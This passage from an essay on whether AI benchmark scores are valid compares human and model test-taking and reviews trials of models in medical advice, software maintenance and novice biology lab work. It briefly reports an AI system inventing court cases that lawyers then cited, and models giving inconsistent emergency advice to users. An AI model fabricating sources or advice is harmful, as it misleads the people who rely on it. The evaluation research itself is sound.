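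The reply also holds only if future models resemble past ones, and a model trained on little besides programming would not. In nearly all these studies the hidden outcome was another benchmark, so they don't show whether a general score predicts useful work. Testing that would take field trials.

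## Human-machine comparisons: does a test measure the same thing in both

When a law firm hires someone who has passed the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, it is using a test to predict useful work. The exam covers the law but doesn't check whether candidates can remember what a client told them yesterday or notice when they are making up a court case, because almost everyone who can learn the law can do these things too. The firm can therefore assume that a person who passes has these abilities, but it doesn't have the same reason to assume this of a language model.

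VentureBeat's *Why exams intended for humans might not be good benchmarks for GPT-4* reports a related objection from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. He argues that bar exams give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills that are hard to test under standard conditions. A model could therefore pass by memorisation and shallow reasoning and still be unable to do much of a lawyer's work. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) mentions three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. We can't tell from this whether the system would have passed the bar exam, but examiners seldom need to test people for that kind of failure.

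Test publishers also try their questions out on people, and those that want to rank candidates usually drop the questions that everybody gets right. Over time, the exam comes to test mainly the skills in which people differ. If a model lacks a skill that all the candidates share, few questions are left that would reveal it.

### Items that favour one group

Measurement invariance is the property that test-takers with the same level of an attribute have the same chance of each response, whichever group they belong to. Formally,

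P(X = x | θ, g) = P(X = x | θ)

for every response x, every level θ of the attribute and every group g. Suppose that an algebra test has one item that gives an equation in words and another that gives it as a graph. Of 100 pupils, 80 are strong at algebra, and of 100 models, 40 are. The table shows invented success rates.

| Item and group | Strong at algebra | Weak at algebra | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
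| Words, pupils | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Words, models | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Graph, pupils | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Graph, models | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The item written in words is invariant. The models do 20 points worse on it than the pupils overall, but only because fewer of them are strong at algebra. The graph item isn't invariant, because models do 30 points worse on it than pupils who are equally good at algebra. Presumably they have trouble reading the graph. A test of graph items would underrate the models' algebra, and a test of problems they had memorised would overrate it.

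For items with more than two possible marks, Sühr and colleagues write the expected mark as a straight line:

X = α + λθ + ε

Here λ is the item's loading, α is the mark expected when θ is 0, and ε is the remainder. To check invariance, researchers usually test first whether the same items cluster in both groups, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether the values of α are equal. Average scores are comparable only if all three hold. If λ is 0.8 in both groups but α is 2 for pupils and 0 for models, a pupil with an ability of 5 has an expected mark of 6, while a model with the same ability has an expected mark of 4.

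These checks can't detect an advantage that applies equally to every item. Analysts can't observe θ directly, so they estimate it from the other items on the test, and an item stands out only if it differs from the rest. If leaked answers raised a model's chances equally on all the items, the model would look more able and no item would look unfair.

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) searched two real exams for items that violate invariance. The exams were a chemistry test of 22 multiple-choice questions, which 931 high-school students had taken, and the mathematical part of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each exam twenty times. For each item, the researchers compared students and chatbots with similar scores on the rest of the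 test.

In chemistry, the students averaged about 71% and the chatbots about 76%, but the two groups differed widely on some questions. On one with a microscopic diagram, 97% of the students' answers were right, compared with 67% of the chatbots'. On one about oxidation and reduction, 37% of the students' answers were right, compared with 80% of the chatbots'. Two chemistry experts concluded that the chatbots did relatively well where a formal rule settles the answer, and relatively badly with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The experts already knew which group each question favoured, and they didn't compare these questions with the ones that hadn't been flagged as favouring either group, so their explanation still needs to be tested on new questions.

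The statistical evidence also has weaknesses. Zeinfeld and colleagues used two methods, and every item that one method flagged appears in the other's results as favouring the opposite group. This looks more like a mislabelled table than a real disagreement, and the raw chemistry scores support the version given here. A more serious problem is that the 120 chatbot answer sheets came from only six chatbots. Sheets from the same chatbot are likely to be similar, so the strengths and weaknesses of a few chatbots could look like the traits of a large group. The researchers checked for false alarms by putting randomly chosen students in the chatbots' place, but those students were all different people, so the check couldn't detect this problem.

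### A short test needs few ways to go wrong

Even if every item were fair, a short exam might show less about a model than about a person. If the only mistake pupils make when adding two two-digit numbers is forgetting to carry, a teacher can detect it with one sum, such as 27 + 35. A model might instead fail on a tenth of the 8,100 possible sums, scattered in no pattern that a teacher would recognise. It would then get every answer right on a test of five random sums 59% of the time.

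Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general argument. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let F be the set of interpretations that people actually hold, including the mistaken ones. A set of questions S is a keystone if

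f ∈ F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f*

and no smaller set would do. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong, so the definition exposes the misunderstanding. A keystone can be very short because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways.

A model may interpret a concept in a way that no person would, and could then answer every keystone question correctly while still having the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. They conclude that a keystone is a valid test for models if models and people have the same possible interpretations. That condition is stricter than necessary. The test would also work if models had only some of the interpretations that people have, or if none of the models' additional interpretations led to correct answers on every keystone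 question.

In the main experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to recognise examples, produce their own and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. Economics doctoral students wrote the game theory examples to classify, and behavioural scientists labelled forty posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

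The "potemkin rate" is based on the share of wrong answers about concepts that a model had defined correctly. It averaged 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. For recognising examples, the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1, which means the models got about 28% of those answers wrong. Claude 3.5 did best at producing examples, with 23% wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62% wrong.

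Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models whether their own examples were valid. On the same doubled scale, the models contradicted themselves at an average rate of 0.22, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. The researchers interpret these contradictions as a sign that models hold conflicting versions of a concept. This explanation fits GPT-4o well but DeepSeek-R1 poorly, since DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04 for self-contradiction but still got 39% of its generated examples wrong. Its mistakes must have been mostly consistent, or cases where it disagreed with the people marking its answers.

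The main experiment had no human comparison group. Its argument requires that people who can define a concept can also use it, and the researchers support this with examples of errors they think no such person would make. Some of the models' errors are strange, such as explaining a rhyme scheme correctly and then writing lines that don't rhyme. But many students can recite a definition of Pareto optimality and then fail to spot an example. If people who gave correct definitions also misjudged 28% of the examples, a correct definition wouldn't be enough to show understanding in people either, and the models' errors wouldn't be distinctively non-human.

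The researchers partly anticipate this objection. They simulated longer keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that performance on further questions improved only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly in a row. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly would do that for only 35% of concepts, so the criterion hides much of any improvement.

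In a second experiment, models that had answered an MMLU question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and marked their own answers. They also wrote deliberately wrong answers and marked those. The potemkin rate, again doubled, was 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because it misses cases where a model marks its own mistake as correct. It is a lower bound on errors, but not every error shows a lack of understanding. A person who slips in a calculation and notices on rereading would also count as having a potemkin, though most teachers would say that the person understands the subject.

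All the models in these experiments are from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The argument doesn't depend on the rates, though. Anyone who uses a human exam to claim that a model understands something has to give a reason to think the exam would reveal the model's mistakes as well as it reveals a pupil's.

### Thirteen laboratory tasks

Laboratory psychologists have recorded how people respond to tasks under carefully varied conditions, so researchers can compare models with people on errors as well as scores. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted thirteen of these tasks to text, gave them to 54 downloadable models from 23 families, and compared the answers with human data from the original studies.

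In the 2-back task, the test-taker sees a series of letters and must say whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Both people and models wrongly say "match" more often for lures, which resemble a true match, than for ordinary letters. But the models also said "match" for 33% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. Researchers who looked only for the effect of lures would miss this difference and conclude that the models behave like people. The higher error rate on ordinary letters appeared in 39 of the 54 models, with no sign that it disappears in larger ones.

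The Stroop task asks for the colour in which a colour word is printed. When the word names a different colour, people's accuracy drops from 98% to 93%, and the models' dropped from 93% to 56%. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters came much closer to human results on this task, but larger models weren't consistently closer across all thirteen tasks.

A task that measures confidence in people can measure something else in models. In one such task, test-takers judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Psychologists use such bets as a sign of how confident people are. Thirty-seven models always made the same bet, including Gemma3 27B, which always bet low even though it was right 87% of the time. The researchers also labelled the two bets A and B and then swapped the labels. Of the 51 models they retested, 30 kept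 choosing the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for, so their bets mostly measured a preference for a letter.

The models had more information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence showed. In another task, people and models answered general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, people rated the right one higher about 71% of the time and models about 57% (50% is chance). Hou and colleagues then looked at the probabilities that models assigned to the two answer options. In the 41 models that allowed a good comparison, these probabilities separated right from wrong answers slightly better than people's ratings did.

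Some differences between human and model results come from adapting the tests to text. In the original word-list task, people hear sixteen words, recall what they can and improve over five rounds. The models had the list in their input, which made it a reading task. They recalled 13.5 words in the first round, compared with 7.2 for people, and didn't improve. The researchers gave none of the text versions to people, so they can't say how much of any difference comes from the new format rather than the test-taker.

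They also compared how scores on different tasks correlated in people and in models. If tasks that psychologists group together, such as tests of working memory, draw on a shared ability, scores on them should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tasks from other groups. In a sample of 345 people who had done five of the tasks, the average correlation was 0.16 higher within groups than between them. In the models, it was 0.02 lower. The difference between people and models is uncertain, because its 95% interval, from −0.10 to 0.37, includes zero. In a second human sample, the result depended on how the researchers scored one of the tasks.

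A test of prediction was also inconclusive. Knowing a model's scores on the other tasks in a group reduced the error in predicting its score on the remaining task by 3%, with an interval from −6% to 6%. Of all possible groupings of the same sizes, 15% did at least as well. The psychologists' categories may still apply to models in some form, but these data are not good evidence that a model has "working memory" in the sense that people do.

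### How many models are in the sample

The wide intervals in *CogBattery* come partly from the shortage of independent models, the same problem that near-duplicates cause in studies of public leaderboards.

If results within a family correlated at 0.8, 54 models in 23 families would give about as much information as 26 independent models, by the formula given earlier for related questions. The table shows how this affects a measured correlation of 0.30 between two tasks.

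| Independent test-takers | 95% range for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 345 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 54 | 0.04 to 0.53 |
| 26 | −0.10 to 0.62 |

Related models can also create correlations. Suppose ten versions of one model say "match" too often and bet low because the developer trained the original to give short, cautious answers. False alarms and low bets will be correlated across the sample, and an analyst may mistake the effect of one training decision for an ability. Hou and colleagues therefore resampled whole families when they calculated their intervals. Treating the 54 models as unrelated would probably have made the structure look more certain than it is.

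A good match with the human structure can be just as misleading if the researcher doesn't report how close a match chance alone would produce. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares the factors in models' and people's answers to workplace questionnaires. On one questionnaire about engagement at work, the average similarity was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. But random rearrangements of the data gave an average of 0.76, because a fair match is easy to get by chance with seventeen items and three factors. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance.

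### Whether AI systems need tests of their own

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI systems and develop new ones. In their view, treating a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing one is measuring. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number even though the arm has no pulse. They think human tests would have to be validated from scratch for models, because publishers fitted the items to people and the trait itself may depend on having a body and a social life.

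The case that a test measures different things in people and models is strongest for personality and attitude questionnaires. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) found the expected structure in people's answers but no meaningful structure in the models' answers, and an earlier study found models that agreed with both a statement and its opposite. The evidence is more mixed for exams in chemistry or mathematics. A correct answer to a chemistry question is correct whether a person or a model gives it, and an exam score can support a narrow claim about similar questions without any claim about a human trait.

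New tests could repeat the mistakes of old ones. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called "IntelliBench", made of questions that experts find hard. Its creators claim that it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If those other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the correlation is evidence that IntelliBench doesn't either. The creators would need to make a prediction that could fail, such as that IntelliBench scores will be strongly related to something other than benchmark results.

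Using benchmarks only to rank models doesn't require invariance between models and humans, because no human appears in the ranking. Sühr and colleagues accept that such rankings have driven progress in machine learning. But a ranking that claims to order models by an attribute does require invariance among the models, and they doubt that this holds when developers train on different data. By their count, MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Improving a model's law score by ten points therefore raises its total as much as improving its chemistry score by 58 points, but it would be odd to say that both improvements made the model more intelligent by the same amount.

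Another reply is that testing methods can transfer to models even where the tests themselves don't. Researchers have used item response curves, without any human data, to help find wrong answer keys in benchmarks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies the methods of questionnaire design to an instrument made for models. Researchers can also run experiments on models that they can't run on pupils, such as giving a model the same question again with the options reordered, or training two models on identical material before a test. Sühr and colleagues welcome all this, so the reply supports their programme more than it opposes it.

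Their slogan is still broader than their argument. A teacher who sets homework needs to know which exam questions a chatbot can answer, and the human exam is the right test for that. The 33% false alarms in the 2-back task also looked strange only because there were human data to compare them with. A learning scientist writing in Communications of the ACM makes a narrower claim, that ranking AI systems against people by their scores on human exams is a faulty comparison. That seems right, because such a ranking needs invariance more than almost any other use of a score does, and the people who publish one rarely test for it.

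### Who is taking the test

Even a test made for AI would need agreement on what counts as the test-taker. Sühr and colleagues observe that some researchers treat a model as an individual and others as a population, because instructions can make one model answer like many different people. Time to think also matters. Of the models that did better than chance on the 2-back task in *CogBattery*, only the three that reason at length before answering reached 80% accuracy (averaged over matches and non-matches). But these were different models from the rest, so their success may not come from the reasoning alone.

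The harness, the software that presents the items to a model and controls its tools, memory and attempts, can also change a score. Suppose a benchmark consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the test-taker has to work out by playing, and a model scores 60% with one harness and 95% with another. The first harness is the same for every developer's models. The model's developer designed the second, which helps the model manage its context, the record of earlier steps it can consult.

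Both the model and the software contributed to the 95%. The lower score shows that the model needed suitable software to get nearly everything right. But the software alone can't explain the higher score, since a weak model with a good record of its earlier moves would still have to learn the rules. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, one suitable set of conditions is enough to show that a model has a capability. That favours the higher score, provided that the second harness didn't contain help specific to this benchmark. The lower score is the better guide to how the model compares with others under equal conditions.

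School examiners fix the time, instructions and permitted materials so that differences in scores reflect differences between pupils, but they make exceptions. A pupil with poor eyesight may get large print in a history exam, because eyesight is irrelevant to history. A pupil with dyslexia may have someone read the questions aloud in a history exam but not in a reading exam, where this help would replace the skill being tested. To decide such cases, examiners must know what the exam is meant to measure.

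The same reasoning applies to the developer's harness. If the games are supposed to measure how well a system infers rules, difficulty handling a long record of moves is an irrelevant obstacle, like small print, and the harness removes it. But if keeping track of one's own experience is part of learning in a new environment, the harness supplies part of the ability being tested. People use their own memory in the games, but that doesn't settle whether a system should be allowed the harness, because a person's memory is part of the person being tested.

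Giving every model the same harness may also favor one developer's models, just as a fixed time limit favors fast writers. A rival that scored 70% with the shared harness and 75% with its own developer's would beat the first model in one comparison and lose badly in the other. Running several models with several harnesses would show whether a gain comes from the harness in general or from its pairing with a particular model. Unlike an examiner, who can't separate pupils from their memories, an evaluator can change a model's memory, tools and thinking time one by one and publish a score for each combination.

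Until such results are common, the most useful score is the one from conditions closest to the intended use. A company that plans to run the model with its developer's software can reasonably give more weight to the 95%. A company that wants to put the model in its own system has more reason to look at the 60%, and to test that system on the same games before relying on either score.

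## Field studies and trials: do scores predict useful work

A company can test its system on the right games, with the right software, and still not know whether the system will save its staff time. Colleges have a similar question about applicants, which they can answer by comparing admitted students' admission test scores with their grades a year later. A score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts a later criterion, such as those grades.

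### What an admission test predicts

The correlation between admission-test scores and first-year grades is usually modest, often around 0.35. At that level, the scores account for only about 12% of the variance in grades. They can still help a college, because if scores and grades both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two students picked at random will get the better grades about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

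The correlation also understates how well the test sorts applicants, because nobody knows what grades the rejected ones would have got. The admitted students' scores are closer together than the applicants' were, and a narrower spread lowers the correlation. Testing specialists call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation among all applicants, and u the standard deviation of the admitted students' scores divided by that of all applicants' scores. The correlation among the admitted students is then

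r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

provided that grades rise in a straight line with scores and scatter equally around it. If r is 0.50 and u is two-thirds, r′ is 0.36. For the same reason, benchmark scores may predict usefulness less well among the leading AI models than across models in general.

Researchers can't easily check benchmarks the way colleges check admissions tests, by correlating scores with later grades. With a thousand students, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.40. With ten independent models, the interval would be −0.36 to 0.80, and many models are closely related, which makes the estimate even less certain. Developers also replace models faster than researchers can study them. And while students earn most of their grades alone, a model's usefulness depends on who is using it, what they ask and whether they notice its mistakes.

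Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from randomized trials. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance, and compare the results. Such a trial measures how access to a particular model affected particular people's work. It can show that a high benchmark score didn't guarantee a useful result, but with only a few models it can't show how usefulness rises with the score.

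### Medical advice for the public

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether models with this kind of knowledge help ordinary people decide what to do about their symptoms. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each person took the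 patient's part in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone suggests a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition comes up in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
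| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a model as for people with a model. All four groups chose the right action about equally often.

Bean and colleagues read thirty of the conversations closely and found that in sixteen, the user's first message left out relevant details. In seven of those sixteen, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Users were poor at picking out the correct ones, and their final lists were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. Some of the advice was also inconsistent. When two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told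 one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The fall from about 95% to 34% probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and users named only 1.3 conditions on average. The fall was much smaller for the course of action, where everyone chose exactly one, from an average of 56% to about 43%. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act from a script. People in real pain might describe it better, or be too frightened to describe it well.

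Bean and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of 60%, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Across the thirty combinations of model and scenario, benchmark scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated, so a model's knowledge of a condition was a poor guide to whether its users would recognise it. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether higher-scoring models help people more, because it covers only three models and roughly two dozen questions per scenario.

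Simulated users did not predict the failures well either. The researchers had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations, and these simulated patients did better than the real participants, choosing the right action 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their results were weakly related to real people's choice of action and unrelated to the conditions people named. The same problem could affect the customer-service tests that Saxon and colleagues proposed, in which a second model plays the traveller. Such a test may well catch a chatbot breaking the airline's policy, but someone should check its failure rate against real conversations before trusting it.

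Medical training doesn't ensure that people use AI well. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which experts did real work with and without AI. Researchers at METR, the organisation that publishes time horizons, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and a random draw decided for each whether they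 could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

The trial measured the relative change in the time a task took:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI forbidden] − 1

The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and economists and machine learning experts predicted savings of nearly 40%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI were by chance slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this. Its 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%, so it is fairly clear that AI slowed the work, but not by how much.

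Screen recordings showed the programmers spending less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the programmers' own expertise was part of the reason for the slowdown, which was larger on tasks they knew well. The projects were also very large, and the AI lacked people's unwritten knowledge of them. A beginner on a small new project might have worked much faster with the same tools, and the researchers warn against applying their result to other settings.

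In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer AI tools that included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the work on which AI saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at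 once had trouble reporting how long a task took.

### Code that passes the tests

When the first trial took place, the best models could fix 40% to 52% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR (2026) later examined whether such fixes were good enough to use. Four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project's code) reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The fixes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. They came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each fix.

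The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. If maintainers approved a model's fixes for 34% of the problems, for example, its adjusted rate would be 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average (standard error 2.7), and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the problem at all.

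The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI fixes as often as good human ones. If they recognised some of the human fixes from the project's history, 68% is too high and the gap looks bigger than it is. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the benchmark's tests, although some of those tests fail correct solutions. A small check found such a test in only one of 27 problems, so this probably matters less. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a fix after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code.

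Maintainers' approval also seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but this finding is fragile. When the analysis included only models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting experiments, including tests in virology, so governments and AI companies worry that the models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to work through five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods. Half could use only the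 internet, and the other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial provides little evidence about how models affect completion. The data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

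People with models did better on less demanding measures. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, and a higher share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues planned that analysis only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

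Models helped novices much more when the tasks were done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought it close to that of experts or of the models alone. The two results aren't directly comparable because the participants and tasks differed, but they suggest that much of the difficulty lay in the laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. Some of the difficulty also came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. A written test of such problems might therefore have predicted part of the trial's result.

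### Testing samples of the work itself

If exam questions predict work poorly, a benchmark can use pieces of the work instead. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), one of the benchmarks in Zhu's study, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. OpenAI argues that statistics on how firms use AI arrive too late, whereas such a test can show what to expect before firms adopt the technology. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version. When the benchmark came out, the best system met this standard on only 2.5% of the projects.

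Collecting real work is expensive. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce and cover less than 5% of American occupations. Their own benchmarks, EconEvals, cost less than $1,000. They started from the US Department of Labor's list of 1,016 occupations and the activities each involves. For some activities, they found suitable requests among 4.5 million published chatbot conversations. For the rest, one language model simulated a worker asking for help, and another checked that the request was realistic and included everything needed to answer it. A judge model then compared each answer with one from a reference model.

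Ten models ranked in a broadly similar order on invented and real requests, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 across the twenty activities that had both. Of the 37 real-request benchmarks with a clear winner, the open model gpt-oss-120b won 35, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may be unusually good at these tasks, or the judge may favor its style.

Wan and colleagues also report that benchmarks built for an occupation predict GDPval scores for that occupation better than general benchmarks do. Zhu says more cautiously that the occupational benchmarks predicted the scores at least as well in most of the comparisons. With ten models the evidence can't be strong, because a single correlation of 0.67 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. GDPval is also a benchmark, like the held-out scores Zhu predicted, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show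 that either benchmark predicts how models perform in an office.

Using a work sample reduces the number of inferences needed to get from a score to useful work, but some are still needed. GDPval has about thirty tasks per occupation, so a 50% win rate in one occupation has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The tasks also come with instructions and materials, whereas at work somebody has to find the right files, learn what the client really wants and notice when the instructions are wrong. In simulations of people using chatbots at work, Wan and colleagues found that privacy rules and companies' private software were among the main limits on time savings.

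An employer also has to allow for the time it takes to check the output. Suppose a task takes a worker t minutes, that requesting and checking an AI draft takes c minutes, and that the draft is good enough with probability p. If the worker redoes every bad draft from scratch, the expected time is

T = c + (1 − p)t

and the AI saves time only if p is greater than c/t. With a 60-minute task and drafts that are good half the time, the worker saves 20 minutes if checking takes 10, and loses 10 minutes if it takes 40. The same work-sample score can therefore justify using a model in one office and not in the next.

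This calculation assumes that the worker spots every bad draft. When no one checks the work, the pattern of errors matters more. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone but not to work alone. If the agent always fails on the same tasks, a firm can avoid giving it those tasks, but not if the failures change from one run to the next. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily, while a combined measure of consistency, robustness and the models' ability to predict their own failures improved only slightly.

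### Why a high score can precede a poor outcome

Some benchmarks test only part of a skill. SWE-bench's tests check what a program does, but maintainers also care whether other people can read and maintain it. A written virology exam doesn't test whether someone can use a pipette. Better tests can reduce these gaps. For example, adding a code review to SWE-bench would make its scores predict better what maintainers accept.

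A more complete test of the model alone wouldn't have predicted the medical result, because the problem was largely in how the model and the person interacted. The models could identify the conditions when they were given the whole scenario. Users might do much better with a model trained to ask about missing symptoms and list the most likely condition first, even if it knew no more medicine. In the biology trial, it is harder to tell whether the model's knowledge or its interaction with people limited the result, because no model did the laboratory work alone.

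The third possibility is that the score predicts useful work reasonably well but the outcome measure is bad. If the outcome measure has reliability q, meaning that a fraction q of its variance is real and the rest is noise, a true correlation r appears as r√q. A true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.35 if half the variance were noise. The maintainers' decisions were noisy in this way, since they rejected nearly a third of the human fixes that had already been accepted. METR could correct for this only because it had measured their inconsistency.

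Bias in the criterion is harder to correct, and it can make AI look more useful than it is. After finishing the first METR trial, the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down, so a survey would have shown a benefit. Counting output can also mislead, because AI can produce longer code that does the same job. Anthropic's staff reportedly merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. He estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output if the code is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

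Estimates of hours saved can also mislead because, as Epoch AI notes, people use AI to write some code that they would never have written by hand. If an agent builds a tool that would have taken a team twenty hours to write, but the team would otherwise have done without it, the team has gained whatever the tool is worth to it rather than saved twenty hours. In its survey, METR (2026) therefore asked programmers separately about the speed of their work and its value.

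AI assistance may also create work for other people, which a study that measured only the developer's own output would miss. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers were producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output.

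### Benchmark progress that carried over

Scores predict useful work most clearly when the test is almost the same as the job, as in the speech recognition competitions that Raji and colleagues credit with real progress. A system that transcribes a representative set of recordings more accurately will usually also transcribe better in everyday use, and its users don't have to do much to benefit.

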